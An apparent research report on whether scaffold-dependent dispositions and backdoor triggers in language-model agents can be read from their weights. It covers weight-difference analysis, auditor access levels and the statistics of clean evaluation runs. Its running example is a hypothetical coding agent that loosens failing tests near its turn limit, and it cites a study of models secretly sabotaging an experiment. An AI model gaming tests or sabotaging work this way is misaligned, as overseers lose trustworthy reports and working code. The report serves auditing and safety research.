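# Whether scaffold-dependent dispositions remain readable in a model's weights

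## Scaffolds, conditional dispositions and what an auditor can see

A language model is a function that takes text as input and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine that function. A model alone only produces text. To use it for tasks such as repairing a program or searching the web, developers surround it with ordinary software, called a scaffold, that supplies instructions, runs commands, stores notes between sessions and feeds the results back as more text. Many engineers now call the scaffold a "harness", though *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) says the meaning of that word is still settling. A model and its scaffold together make up an agent.

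Some tendencies that a model learns in training appear only when it runs inside a scaffold, which makes the model harder to evaluate before deployment. One view is that any such tendency must be in the weights, so inspecting the weights can reveal it. The opposing view is that an auditor who does not know what triggers the tendency has no way to find it. Assessing these views requires some understanding of how a scaffold changes a model's input and of the different things people can mean when they say that a behaviour is "in the weights".

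### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a user's own machine. Suppose a user asks it to repair a function. The scaffold first assembles a prompt: general instructions, a list of available tools with the format for calling each, a message about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the current working directory, and then the user's request. The model responds with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a shell command. If it requests a tool call, the scaffold executes it, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

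The model carries nothing over between these queries. Codex sends the whole conversation each time, and each prompt is an exact prefix of the next. When the conversation grows past a threshold, the scaffold compacts it, replacing the history with a shorter list of items. One of those items is encrypted, so a user who logs everything on their own machine still cannot read all of what the model receives after compaction.

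The scaffold in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) builds its opening instructions from modules for persona, memory from earlier sessions, tool guidance, facts about the machine, behavioural rules and special skills. It then cycles through building the context, calling the model, sending the output to a tool or to final delivery, collecting the result, and checking whether the context has grown too long. The model can also start other agents and wait for them.

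In symbols, let $c_t$ be the context at step $t$, meaning all the text the model receives before its next output. Let $\theta$ be the weights, $a_t$ the output and $o_{t+1}$ whatever comes back from the tools. Then

$$a_t \sim \pi(a \mid c_t; \theta), \qquad c_{t+1} = S(c_t, a_t, o_{t+1}).$$

The model's policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each output in each context, and $\sim$ means that the output is a random draw from those probabilities. $S$ is the scaffold, here only a rule for building the next context. Published notations divide the context into more parts. *ReAcTree* (2025) lists an initial prompt, a goal and the sequence of past observations and actions, while *From Storage to Experience* (2026) separates the standing instruction, the current observation and whatever the scaffold retrieves from external memory. These parts are all inputs to the same function, so a single $c$ can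 represent them.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) writes an agent's overall policy as a combination of a model policy and a scaffold policy, which covers prompting, tool routing, memory and orchestration. *Externalization in LLM Agents* goes further and locates agency in the coupling of the two. That may well be the right way to think about agents, but a question about weights concerns only the model policy, $\pi(a \mid c; \theta)$. If a scaffold's own code deleted files whenever the disk filled up, we shouldn't expect to find that behavior in the model's weights, and its absence there would not be a failure of inspection. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) makes the same distinction. It describes the model as a learned function from context to output, and the harness as determining what the model sees, which tools it may call, where state is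 stored and when the run may stop.

### Conditional dispositions

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way when certain conditions hold. A glass is fragile while it stands on the shelf. For a language model, a conditional disposition is a pair $(C, B)$, where $C$ is a set of contexts and $B$ is a behaviour that is likely inside $C$ and rare outside it:

$$\pi(B \mid c; \theta) \text{ is high for typical } c \in C, \text{ and low for typical } c \notin C.$$

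What counts as "typical" here depends on the distribution of contexts. A behaviour that is rare across ordinary chats may be common across the contexts that one company's scaffold produces.

A hypothetical coding agent has the job of making a program pass its tests. When a tool reports failures, the agent repairs the code if plenty of turns remain, but if few remain, it opens the test files and loosens the tests until the broken code passes. It never does this in chat, and if a user asks about the practice, it correctly explains why nobody should do it. Here $C$ is the set of contexts with a file-writing tool, a report of failing tests and a sign that the run is nearly over, and $B$ is a tool call that weakens a test.

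This is a scaffold-dependent disposition, one whose conditions are met only in contexts that some scaffold produces. Small differences between scaffolds can matter. Suppose one scaffold prints the number of remaining turns after every tool result, while another keeps the same count in its own code and never prints it. Under the second scaffold, the model might never receive a context in $C$, though its weights are the same. Compaction could have a similar effect by dropping the failure report. A context in $C$ could also arise in a chat window if someone pasted in the tool definitions, the failing test log and the turn counter, since the model would receive nearly the same text, but nobody does this by chance.

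A trigger is the feature of the context that switches a conditional behaviour on. A backdoor is a conditional behaviour that somebody has deliberately trained into a model along with its trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes the range of triggers in the backdoor literature. Some are fixed strings, such as the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and others are conditions on meaning, such as the topic of the prompt or a mention of events after the model's training data ends.

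Triggers can also arise without anyone planting them. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, use that name for misaligned behaviour that appears only in response to contextual cues. They worry that such cues become triggers when bad examples slip into training among good ones. The test-editing agent is also an accidental case. Perhaps training rewarded passing tests within a turn limit, and loosening the tests sometimes earned the reward. Its trigger would then be a combination of facts about the state of a task rather than a secret phrase.

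### Four claims behind one phrase

Someone who says that the test-editing habit is "in the weights" may mean only that the weights $\theta$ determine how probable a test edit is in every context, whether or not anyone computes that probability. A disposition that the weights determine in this way is encoded, regardless of whether an auditor can detect it.

The remaining claims are about what an auditor can extract, so whether they are true depends on that auditor's knowledge and resources. The weakest claim is detection, which means that the auditor can tell that something is there, though the answer may be only a yes or no. For example, an auditor might conclude that training taught the coding agent something besides better programming without knowing what it was.

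Naming a disposition requires more than detecting it, and it covers both identifying the behavior and identifying the condition that triggers it. An auditor might learn that the model tends to rewrite tests without learning when it does so, or might notice that training made the model unusually responsive to turn counters without learning how it responds to them. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, similarly separates detection from naming. A method that classifies a suspect model returns a label, whereas a method that recovers a trigger has to return one of the trigger's tokens.

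Confirmation means producing the behaviour by running the model. To test the hypothetical agent, an auditor would set up a repository with failing tests, then run the agent a hundred times with the counter down to two turns and a hundred times with forty turns remaining. A candidate trigger read from the weights needs this check, as Petrowitsch and colleagues point out, because a model can learn to respond to a phrase from its training data without that phrase triggering any bad behaviour.

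Confirming a trigger also settles detection, since an auditor who can switch the behaviour on has shown that it exists, but detecting a disposition does not confirm its trigger. An auditor can also confirm the behaviour first, by luck, when a test run happens to fall within $C$ and the agent openly edits a test. The auditor must then still work out which features of that context mattered. Detection, trigger identification and confirmation all require the disposition to be encoded in the weights, and the dispute is over how much encoding contributes beyond making them possible.

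### What an auditor may hold

An auditor is someone who must judge a model's dispositions with specified access and a limited budget. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) provides the usual terms for types of access. With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as output probabilities. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the weights, internal activations and gradients (which measure how a small change somewhere in the model would change its output), and can train the model further. The paper also describes "de facto" white-box access, in which auditors may run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its weights. Outside-the-box access is separate and covers training data, source code, documentation and deployment details.

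Later papers define these categories differently. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count training on the auditor's own data as grey-box access. They grade information about the model separately, on three levels of disclosure, and only the fullest level includes the scaffold's architecture, such as how it constructs prompts. An evaluator could therefore have every weight and still not know what text the model receives in use. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for nearly the reverse case, in which a company deploying someone else's model has the prompts, tool-call records and orchestration settings but not the weights. Knowledge of the scaffold and access to the weights are therefore best treated as separate kinds of access.

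| What the auditor holds | What it makes possible | In the case of the test-editing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Sending contexts and recording the responses | The edits show only if a context includes failing tests and a low turn count |
| Weights of the suspect model | Examining activations and gradients, training the model further | The whole policy is available, old and new habits together |
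| Weights of the base model | Subtracting one set of weights from the other | The auditor can isolate what the last round of training changed |
| Clean comparison models | Estimating what ordinary training does to the same base | Changes that any coding practice would bring can be discounted |
| Training scaffolds | Generating contexts like those in training | The auditor can run the agent down to its last turns on purpose |

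The base model is the model before the training under examination, and it can be a later version than the raw pretrained model. If an agent learned bad habits during a final round of reinforcement learning, the useful base is the version from just before that round. Clean comparison models are other models trained from the same base without the suspect behaviour. Khilar gives the auditor a handful of these. Petrowitsch and colleagues use stricter controls, trained on the same prompts as the backdoored model, including the trigger, but with normal answers. These controls are excellent for testing a method, but a real auditor could not build them because that requires knowing the trigger.

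Training scaffolds have their own row because they may differ from the deployment scaffold. If the hypothetical agent learned its habit in a laboratory environment with a twenty-turn limit and a particular way of printing the count, a customer's scaffold might reproduce those conditions only occasionally. Studying the customer's scaffold, even closely, would then reveal little about where the habit came from.

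In practice, auditors tend to have the level of access shown in the top row of the table. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators rarely if ever receive model internals or training data. Auditors also have little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week.

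### The residual stream and the weight difference

For an auditor who does hold the weights, the next problem is what they look like. A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Both add their results to the vector. With some rescaling steps left out, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes the vector after layer $\ell$ as

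$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector once attention has made its addition. This running sum is the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything that the components so far have added. In the test-editing agent, attention would have to carry the failure report and the turn count, perhaps thousands of tokens back, to the position where the model is about to produce its next tool call.

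A weight matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Multiplying a vector $a$ by a matrix $W$ gives a new vector $Wa$, each entry of which is a weighted sum of the entries of $a$. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability articles, a component "reads" from the residual stream by multiplying it by such a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a result back. The vectors produced along the way are called activations. Unlike weights, activations exist only when the model runs on a particular context, so a method that studies them is limited to behaviours that its data happen to trigger. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) studies weights to avoid this limit.

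They define the weight difference for one matrix as the trained version minus the base version:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{post}} - W_{\text{base}}, \qquad W_{\text{post}}\,a - W_{\text{base}}\,a = \Delta W\, a.$$

So $\Delta W\,a$ is exactly what training changed in this matrix's output for the input $a$. (In a running model the input changes as well, because training has altered the earlier layers.) A difference matrix can have millions of entries, and staring at them is hopeless. The singular value decomposition rewrites the matrix as a sum of simple pieces in order of size:

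$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{T}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \Delta W\, a = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot a)\, u_i.$$

Each piece takes $v_i \cdot a$, the component of the input $a$ along the direction $v_i$, multiplies it by the strength $\sigma_i$, and moves the output that far along the direction $u_i$. If $\sigma_1$ is 5 and the input has a component of 2 along $v_1$, the output moves 10 units along $u_1$. If the input is at right angles to $v_1$, this piece adds nothing to the output, however large $\sigma_1$ is. The vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ are called singular vectors, and the "top" ones are those with the largest $\sigma_i$.

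This form can be compared with $(C, B)$, since the $v_i$ describe what the retrained matrix responds to and the $u_i$ describe what it then does. Zhong and Raghunathan use this by taking the top $u_i$ of the two matrices in each layer that write into the residual stream. Petrowitsch and colleagues also examine the matrices that read from it, to look for the trigger.

The comparison is loose, though. The residual stream has no built-in basis, as Petrowitsch and colleagues put it, so each layer may represent a concept along any direction that later layers can use. A singular vector is therefore a list of numbers that someone has to interpret. "Top" also means only that the matrix changed most along that direction, and for a coding agent the largest changes may simply be improvements in its Python. A report of failing tests and a low turn count might each have their own direction, but plenty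 of harmless behaviour would also use those directions, and the combination that triggers the test editing might exist only in how several layers work together.

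## The argument that every learned disposition is in the weights

A disposition that exists only in how several layers work together is still in those layers' weights. On the optimistic view, scaffold-dependent dispositions are therefore no more mysterious than any others, since training changes only the weights, which people can inspect. Nobody seems to have published this argument about scaffolds in quite this form. Its central premise, that AI systems are "white boxes", comes from *AI is easy to control* (2023), an essay by the machine learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. This report reconstructs the application to scaffolds from that premise and from how language models work.

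### From training to the weight difference

Suppose the hypothetical agent that loosens tests learned to do so through reinforcement learning. It did thousands of coding tasks inside a scaffold, and after each batch an optimiser adjusted the weights to make the highly rewarded outputs more probable. When training ended, the developers kept the new weights. The training conversations did not become part of the model, so anything the agent retains from those tasks must be in the weights.

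The weights also stay the same while the agent works. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023) contrasts today's language models with a person whose brain changes permanently after ten minutes of thinking about a hard science question. An auditor who examines a model can therefore expect the same weights to run later, unless someone retrains it.

The argument also needs the premise that the weights and the context together fix the probability of every output. A scaffold only builds the context, so it has no separate channel into the model. (Software can also change how it draws from the model's probabilities, for example by always taking the most probable token, but that happens after the model has calculated them.)

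Now let $\theta_0$ be all the base model's weights, $\theta_1$ the trained model's, and $\Delta\theta = \theta_1 - \theta_0$ the weight differences of every matrix taken together. For any context $c$ and any output $a$,

$$\pi(a \mid c; \theta_1) - \pi(a \mid c; \theta_0) = \int_0^1 \nabla_\theta\, \pi(a \mid c;\, \theta_0 + s\,\Delta\theta) \cdot \Delta\theta \; ds.$$

The formula adds up the changes in the probability of a test edit as the weights move in tiny steps from their old values to their new ones. The gradient $\nabla_\theta\, \pi$ gives the effect of a small change in each weight, and $s$ runs from 0 at the base model to 1 at the trained one. The total is exactly the difference that training made in that context. If $\Delta\theta$ were zero, the difference would be zero in every context. This is calculus rather than a discovery about neural networks, so it applies equally whether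 the trigger is a secret phrase, a turn counter or anything else.

An auditor with both sets of weights can compare their difference, $\Delta\theta$, with the changes that other training runs produce, calculate gradients through it, and edit it. Even for a very large model, $\Delta\theta$ fits on a few hard drives. Behavioral tests, by contrast, can cover only a negligible fraction of possible inputs, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ contexts of a thousand tokens each.

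Editing provides perhaps the best evidence for the optimistic view. If the auditor restores the base weights, everything the agent learned in training disappears in every context, including contexts nobody has thought of. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, or even whether there is one. However, the agent also loses its improvement at Python. A finer edit might restore the base weights in only one layer, but to check that it worked, the auditor needs a context in which the agent would otherwise have loosened a test.

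### What Belrose and Pope meant by a white box

In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Belrose and Pope compare AI systems with people. They write that if we could observe and modify everything in a human brain, we could calculate which changes to its synapses would produce a desired change in behaviour. Parents can't do this, so they rely on rewards, punishments and role models. Developers can do it for an AI system using gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to improve a score.

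They also point out that researchers can reset an AI's memory and repeat an experiment exactly, which psychologists cannot do with a person. This is especially useful for studying agents. An auditor can take the log of a run, go back to the step before the test edit, change the turn counter from two to forty, and query the model again.

Belrose and Pope go further in another passage, arguing that gradient descent would make an AI less likely to secretly plan to kill someone, because it could turn the circuitry behind the plan into circuitry that improves performance. For the test-editing agent, this reasoning supports the opposite conclusion. The optimiser calculates its gradients on the contexts that come up in training, and in those contexts loosening the tests sometimes earned the reward, so the circuitry behind it was already improving performance as the reward measured it. If a bad habit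 shows only in contexts that never come up in training, the optimiser gets no direct signal about it.

Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a comment under Byrnes's post that white-box access and better control over inputs, rewards and training environments are advantages in shaping AIs that people lack when they try to shape other people. But he wasn't sure that the essay was about the same systems he had in mind. He was most worried about AIs far more capable than people, which developers align in a laboratory and then release into a world where much of what they do is hard to monitor. Belrose and Pope say that people fully control an AI's "sensory environment". That seems about right for a laboratory, but less so for a deployed agent, whose next context may include whatever a website or another agent has just sent back.

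Byrnes would prefer everyone to stop using the terms "white box" and "black box", since different fields use them differently. He points out instead that anyone who trains a language model can look at all of its weights and activations and run gradient descent on them. But if the model reliably outputs "apple" after some prompt, it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why it didn't output "banana". By contrast, if an aircraft tends to pitch left in unusually thin air, its designers can probably explain why fairly soon.

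Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a similar complaint in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023). He sees a "huge gap" between having the weights and understanding what goes on inside them. He thinks researchers could probably close the gap eventually, so having the weights is a reason for hope, but that interpretability research is moving too slowly. The slow pace matters even more for auditors, because an outside evaluator with a week to examine a model can't wait years for an explanation.

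Pope's reply to Soares narrows what the premise can support. He says his white-box point is that optimisation with access to a system's internals controls the system better than optimisation without it, even when the person running the optimiser has no idea how the system works inside. He adds that this has almost nothing to do with interpretability. If so, Soares was attacking a claim about interpretability that Pope had not made. But the optimistic argument about auditing needs that claim, or something like it, so it can't simply cite the essay as support.

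Even Pope's narrower point depends on context when the target is a conditional disposition. Gradient descent needs a number to reduce, such as the probability that the model edits a test given a particular failing test log and turn count. An auditor who has that log can lower the probability without understanding any of the model's circuits, but an auditor who has never come across such a log can't compute it.

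### A two-by-two comparison

A small experiment can separate what an agent learned in training from the effects a scaffold has on any model. Suppose an auditor runs the trained agent and its base model many times, both in the scaffold and in ordinary chat, and counts how often each model weakens a test or advises a user to weaken one. The rates in this example are invented.

| | In the scaffold | In chat |
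|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 40% | 1% |
| Base model | 2% | 1% |

Moving the base model from chat into the scaffold raises the rate by 1 point. Moving the trained model raises it by 39 points. The difference between these changes is the interaction:

$$(40 - 1) - (2 - 1) = 38 \text{ points}.$$

Of the 40%, 1 point is the base model's rate in chat, 1 point is what the scaffold adds to the base model, and the other 38 points appear only when the trained model runs in the scaffold. Training adds nothing in chat, so an auditor who tested only there would find 1% for both models and conclude that training had done no harm.

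The model and the scaffold both cause the 38 points, and there is no sensible way to divide the points between them. The points go away if the laboratory restores the old weights, and they might also go away if an engineer stops printing the turn counter. The encoding argument shows that the model's side of the interaction lies in $\Delta\theta$, because the scaffold is the same for both models.

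The result would be different if the base model had also weakened tests in 39% of its scaffold runs. Training would then have added only about 1 percentage point. The habit would still be in the trained model's weights, but it would also have been in the base model's, perhaps learned from code in the pretraining data. Subtracting the base model's weights from the trained model's would therefore cancel most of it. A disposition in the trained model's weights is also in the weight difference only if it came from the training under examination.

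One complication is that an agent's own actions affect which contexts it reaches. Suppose both models loosen the tests 40% of the time when tests are failing and two turns are left. The base model usually finishes early and reaches that situation in 5% of its runs, so its overall rate is $0.05 \times 0.40 = 2\%$. The trained model works more slowly and always reaches it, so its rate is 40%. These are the same rates as in the table, but here training has made the model slower without changing how often it loosens the tests in that situation.

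The auditor can distinguish these cases by recording a context from just before a test edit and giving exactly that text to both models. If the base model makes the edit just as often, it already had the tendency. In either case, training's change is in $\Delta\theta$, but an auditor who searched there for something about tests would be looking for the wrong thing.

### When the scaffold changes the question

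The table also relies on the assumption that a scaffold doesn't change the task itself. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. The study compares six models on four safety benchmarks, with 60,112 scored answers. BBQ measures social bias, and TruthfulQA measures resistance to common misconceptions. The other two test whether models refuse the right requests and, through opinion questions, whether they tend to agree with whatever the user seems to believe (sycophancy).

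Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and calling simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, and the first copy may then revise it. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, separate calls answer the parts, and a final call combines the results.

Models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when they answered directly. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered this by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had preregistered as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points.

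One reason is that three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and map-reduce usually dropped the choices before the text reached the workers. Gringras logged the text that each call received and found markers of answer options in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in only 8 of 423 inputs to the workers. Some of the questions had no options in the first place. When Gringras restored the options on 200 bias and truthfulness questions, four of the five models tested recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while the fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing. The repaired prompt also told the workers to consider the options, which may itself have helped, and the remaining loss could have several causes.

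| Model | Change in safe answers under map-reduce, all benchmarks | Change in resistance to sycophancy under map-reduce | Share of the loss recovered by restoring the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −15.5 points | −16.8 points | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −15.1 | −4.2 | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | −6.9 | +3.3 | 40% |
| Mistral Large 2 | −6.1 | +1.2 | 63% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.9 | +18.8 | 0% |
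| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.8 | no usable data | not tested |

On those 200 questions, about nine-tenths of Opus's loss went away once the scaffold passed along the missing answer options. It would be odd to search Opus's weights for a "map-reduce disposition" to explain that part of the loss. The weights determine how Opus responds to a bias question without its answer options, but the scaffold's code left the options out.

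The scoring software also accounts for some of the drop. Under map-reduce, it failed to extract an answer from 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice responses and counted them as unsafe. Leaving them out reduces Opus's loss on the multiple-choice benchmarks from 14.7 points to 10.7. Two scaffolds that are both called map-reduce can also have very different effects. On the same 50 bias questions, DeepSeek lost 28 points under Gringras's map-reduce but only 4 under a version that also gave the workers the original question and was built with LangChain, a popular agent framework.

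The contribution of the weights is easier to see in the sycophancy results. Opus resisted the user's opinion in 49.0% of its direct answers and 32.2% of its map-reduce answers, while Llama 4's rate rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average across five models rose by only 0.4 points. All the models ran through the same code, so the 35.6-point gap between these two changes must come partly from the models.

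But Opus and Llama were responding to different text, because each model writes its own sub-questions. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or stated opinions in 50.4% of its sets of sub-questions, and Llama in 25.8%. When Opus included such details, it later resisted the user's view 18.7% of the time, compared with 46.0% when it left them out. Like the slow coding agent, Opus may have made its own later contexts worse. Gringras found this pattern afterwards with a text search, and it does not establish a cause. Still, it suggests that the relevant disposition might be a habit of passing on details about the user, which an auditor looking for sycophancy could easily miss.

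A follow-up experiment kept the number of model calls at four and changed only their instructions. Mild wording changed accuracy on BBQ by less than 4 points for every model. Aggressive instructions to check for bias lowered accuracy for all six models, by between 2.3 points (Opus) and 22.0 points (Mistral). Models also more often said that a question had no determinate answer when the passage had given one. How strongly a model reacts to such wording is a property of its weights, but an auditor would have little reason to examine that property without knowing that some scaffold uses the wording.

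Gringras did not test base models, so readers can't trace these differences to particular rounds of training, as they can with the invented 38 points. The benchmarks are also short question-and-answer tasks, which are quite different from an agent working on a repository for hours. Opus 4.6 was the main tool for building the testing software, but the map-reduce loss is still 5.6 points when Gringras leaves Opus out.

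### Scaffold effects on longer tasks

For longer tasks, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, extend the logic of the two-by-two table to 22 agent benchmarks covering work such as software engineering, web navigation and customer service. On each benchmark, they model the log-odds that model $m$ in scaffold $a$ solves task $i$ as

$$\eta_{ima} = \beta_0 + u_i + u_m + u_a + u_{im} + u_{ia} + u_{ma}.$$

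Log-odds are another way to write a probability, with 0 standing for 50%. The term $u_i$ is how easy the task is, $u_m$ is the effect of a model across all scaffolds, and $u_a$ is the effect of a scaffold across all models. The terms with two subscripts are interactions. One of them, $u_{ma}$, is the advantage or disadvantage of a particular model in a particular scaffold, and it corresponds to the 38 points. If the $u_{ma}$ values are large, changing the scaffold can change which model scores highest.

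Scaffold effects are often large. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of rankings of complete systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, was between 0.935 and 0.994. The reliability of rankings of the models themselves was much lower, from 0.148 to 0.841 depending on the benchmark. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even testing on unlimited similar tasks in the same few scaffolds would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. The estimates of scaffold effects are rough because the nine benchmarks that supply most of the data have only two or three scaffolds each.

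These figures measure task success, not misbehaviour, but the same problem applies to an auditor estimating how often a model edits tests. Ten thousand runs in one scaffold would give a very precise rate for that model and scaffold, yet might reveal little about the rate in the next customer's scaffold.

### Instructions in stored memory

Stored memory further complicates the division between model and scaffold because it persists between conversations. Suppose the coding agent's scaffold loads a file of notes at the start of each session, the file includes an instruction to loosen the tests when few turns remain, and the agent follows it. Its weights may contain nothing about this practice beyond a general willingness to follow notes, which its developers wanted. An auditor who inspected the weights could correctly report that the model has no habit of editing tests, but would be wrong to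 conclude that the agent doesn't edit them.

It also matters who wrote the note. A user or an attacker might have written it, or the agent might have written it after an earlier run in which loosening the tests happened to work. If the agent wrote it, the weights encode the disposition that led to the note, a tendency to write down shortcuts that pass, but the particular shortcut is only in the file. Removing the note would then fix the agent only until it wrote another one.

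As with the two models, the auditor can swap the parts, running the base model with the suspicious file and the trained model with an empty one. If the base model loosens tests in 40% of runs and the trained model in 2%, the habit comes from the file, and comparing weights won't find it. If the habit appears only when the trained model has the file, it depends on an interaction again, this time between the weights and the file instead of the scaffold.

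The same problem arises when developers optimise the scaffold as well as the model. Gringras cites work by Rosser and Foerster, who reported a 79.4% safety uplift from an evolutionary search over multi-agent scaffolds. The results of such a search are stored in prompts and code. A search that rewarded passing tests might also produce a prompt that encourages loosening the tests. The premise that training changes only the weights is then false of the agent, though it remains true of the model inside it.

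### From encoded to readable

Apart from those exceptions, the encoding argument seems sound. If the weights stay fixed during use, and if "disposition" means a feature of the model policy rather than of the whole agent, then every scaffold-dependent disposition is encoded in the weights, and every one that a round of training created is encoded in that round's weight difference. Auditors can therefore rely on any such disposition having a physical basis in the model, and on the base weights, if restored, removing whatever that round of training added.

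However, the argument would be just as sound for a disposition no one could ever find. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, but someone can look at the number without knowing them. Similarly, a model's weights determine how it would answer every question on an exam nobody has written yet. So Soares can accept that people have the weights, and Pope can deny that he was talking about interpretability, without either being confused.

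The integral for the effect of training contains $\Delta\theta$, which an auditor with both sets of weights knows in full, but it also contains the context $c$ at every step of the path from the old weights to the new ones. Given the log of a run with failing tests and two turns left, the auditor can calculate to any precision how much training changed the probability that the model edits a test. Without that log, the auditor would need a way to infer from $\Delta\theta$ the contexts in which it matters.

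## The objection that an auditor must know the triggering context

The objection to the optimistic view accepts the whole encoding argument. But "some context reveals the disposition" does not give the auditor that context. The encoding argument establishes only that

$$\text{there is a context } c \text{ for which } \pi(B \mid c; \theta) \text{ is high},$$

whereas an audit needs a procedure that starts from $\theta$ and ends with such a $c$, or at least with a usable description of one.

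Customers produce triggering contexts through ordinary use. If they run the hypothetical coding agent a million times a week, some of those runs will reach failing tests with two turns left. The auditor has far fewer runs and has to think of the situation in advance. The objection is therefore strongest when a disposition's conditions are rare in the contexts an auditor would generate but fairly common in deployment.

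### The size of the search

The simplest case is a secret phrase. Khilar gives the example of a model that agrees with a user's wrong answers whenever the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". The model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens and the phrase takes up four of them, so the number of possible four-token phrases is

$$49{,}152^4 \approx 5.8 \times 10^{18}.$$

An auditor who tried a million of them every second would need about 185,000 years to finish.

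This somewhat overstates the difficulty. Khilar points out that training a model to respond to one phrase plausibly makes close variants work too, so the auditor may not need the exact string. The search also becomes much easier if the auditor can find the trigger one token at a time. If a single correct token produced some measurable change, four passes through the vocabulary would take only 196,608 trials. Whether such a partial signal exists depends on the model and on where the auditor looks. Khilar finds one in the weights of small models with planted triggers.

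A scaffold's context runs to thousands of tokens, so the number of possible contexts is far larger. But that number isn't very informative either, because most of the tokens don't matter. For the test-editing agent, the exact wording of the failure log is probably irrelevant, and only three features of the context matter.

Suppose an auditor describes scaffold contexts by 30 yes-or-no features, and an agent loosens tests in 40% of the runs where three particular features occur together. There are about a billion combinations of features, but if each feature is present half the time, independently of the others, those three will occur together in one run out of eight. Sixty random runs then have a 95% chance of catching the agent loosening tests at least once, even if the auditor doesn't know which three features matter.

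In real test runs, the list of features may omit the relevant one, and features that matter may almost never occur. If the agent usually finishes early during the audit, it will rarely run low on turns, however many repositories the auditor tries. A trigger that depends on compaction can't occur in a testing scaffold that never compacts.

A trigger is hard to find when the auditor's way of generating contexts is unlikely to produce it. The probability is practically zero for a secret phrase, but for an accidental trigger it could be anything from zero to quite high, and a series of clean test runs doesn't reveal how high it is.

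### What clean runs establish

Clean runs do establish something, and the amount is easy to calculate. If the agent misbehaves with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that $n$ runs will all be clean is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that remains reasonably compatible with $n$ clean runs, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

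The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same formula to reinforcement learning policies at a looser 90% confidence. At that level, an evaluator needs 45 episodes without a failure to conclude that the failure rate is below 5%, or 77 if one of them fails.

Ten thousand clean runs put the rate of test edits below about 0.03%. The true rate may well be zero, but it could also be 300 edits per million runs. Many published tests are much smaller. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed twelve models in a simulated AI laboratory whose records showed that the agent had objected to a planned experiment, and counted how often each model secretly sabotaged the experiment in 20 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 runs, Kimi K2.6 in one, and the other ten models in none. For each of those ten, the true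 rate could still be up to 14%.

Lynch and colleagues also warn that a low rate for a model may only mean that they didn't find the version of the scenario most likely to elicit the behaviour. They developed the scenario mainly by iterating against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. More runs of the same version would reduce the statistical uncertainty, but they wouldn't show whether another version would elicit the behaviour more often.

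The bound applies only to the mixture of contexts that the auditor sampled. Let $w_s$ be the share of runs that take place in scaffold $s$, and $p_s$ the rate of misbehaviour there. The overall rate is

$$p = \sum_s w_s\, p_s.$$

Suppose the agent never loosens a test in the scaffolds that the auditor tries, but does so in 40% of runs in one customer's scaffold, which accounts for 1% of deployment. The overall rate is then 0.4%, more than thirteen times the bound from 10,000 clean runs. Another million runs in the original scaffolds would not have revealed the behavior. If the auditor had moved 100 of the 10,000 runs to the customer's scaffold, the agent would have loosened a test in about 40 of them.

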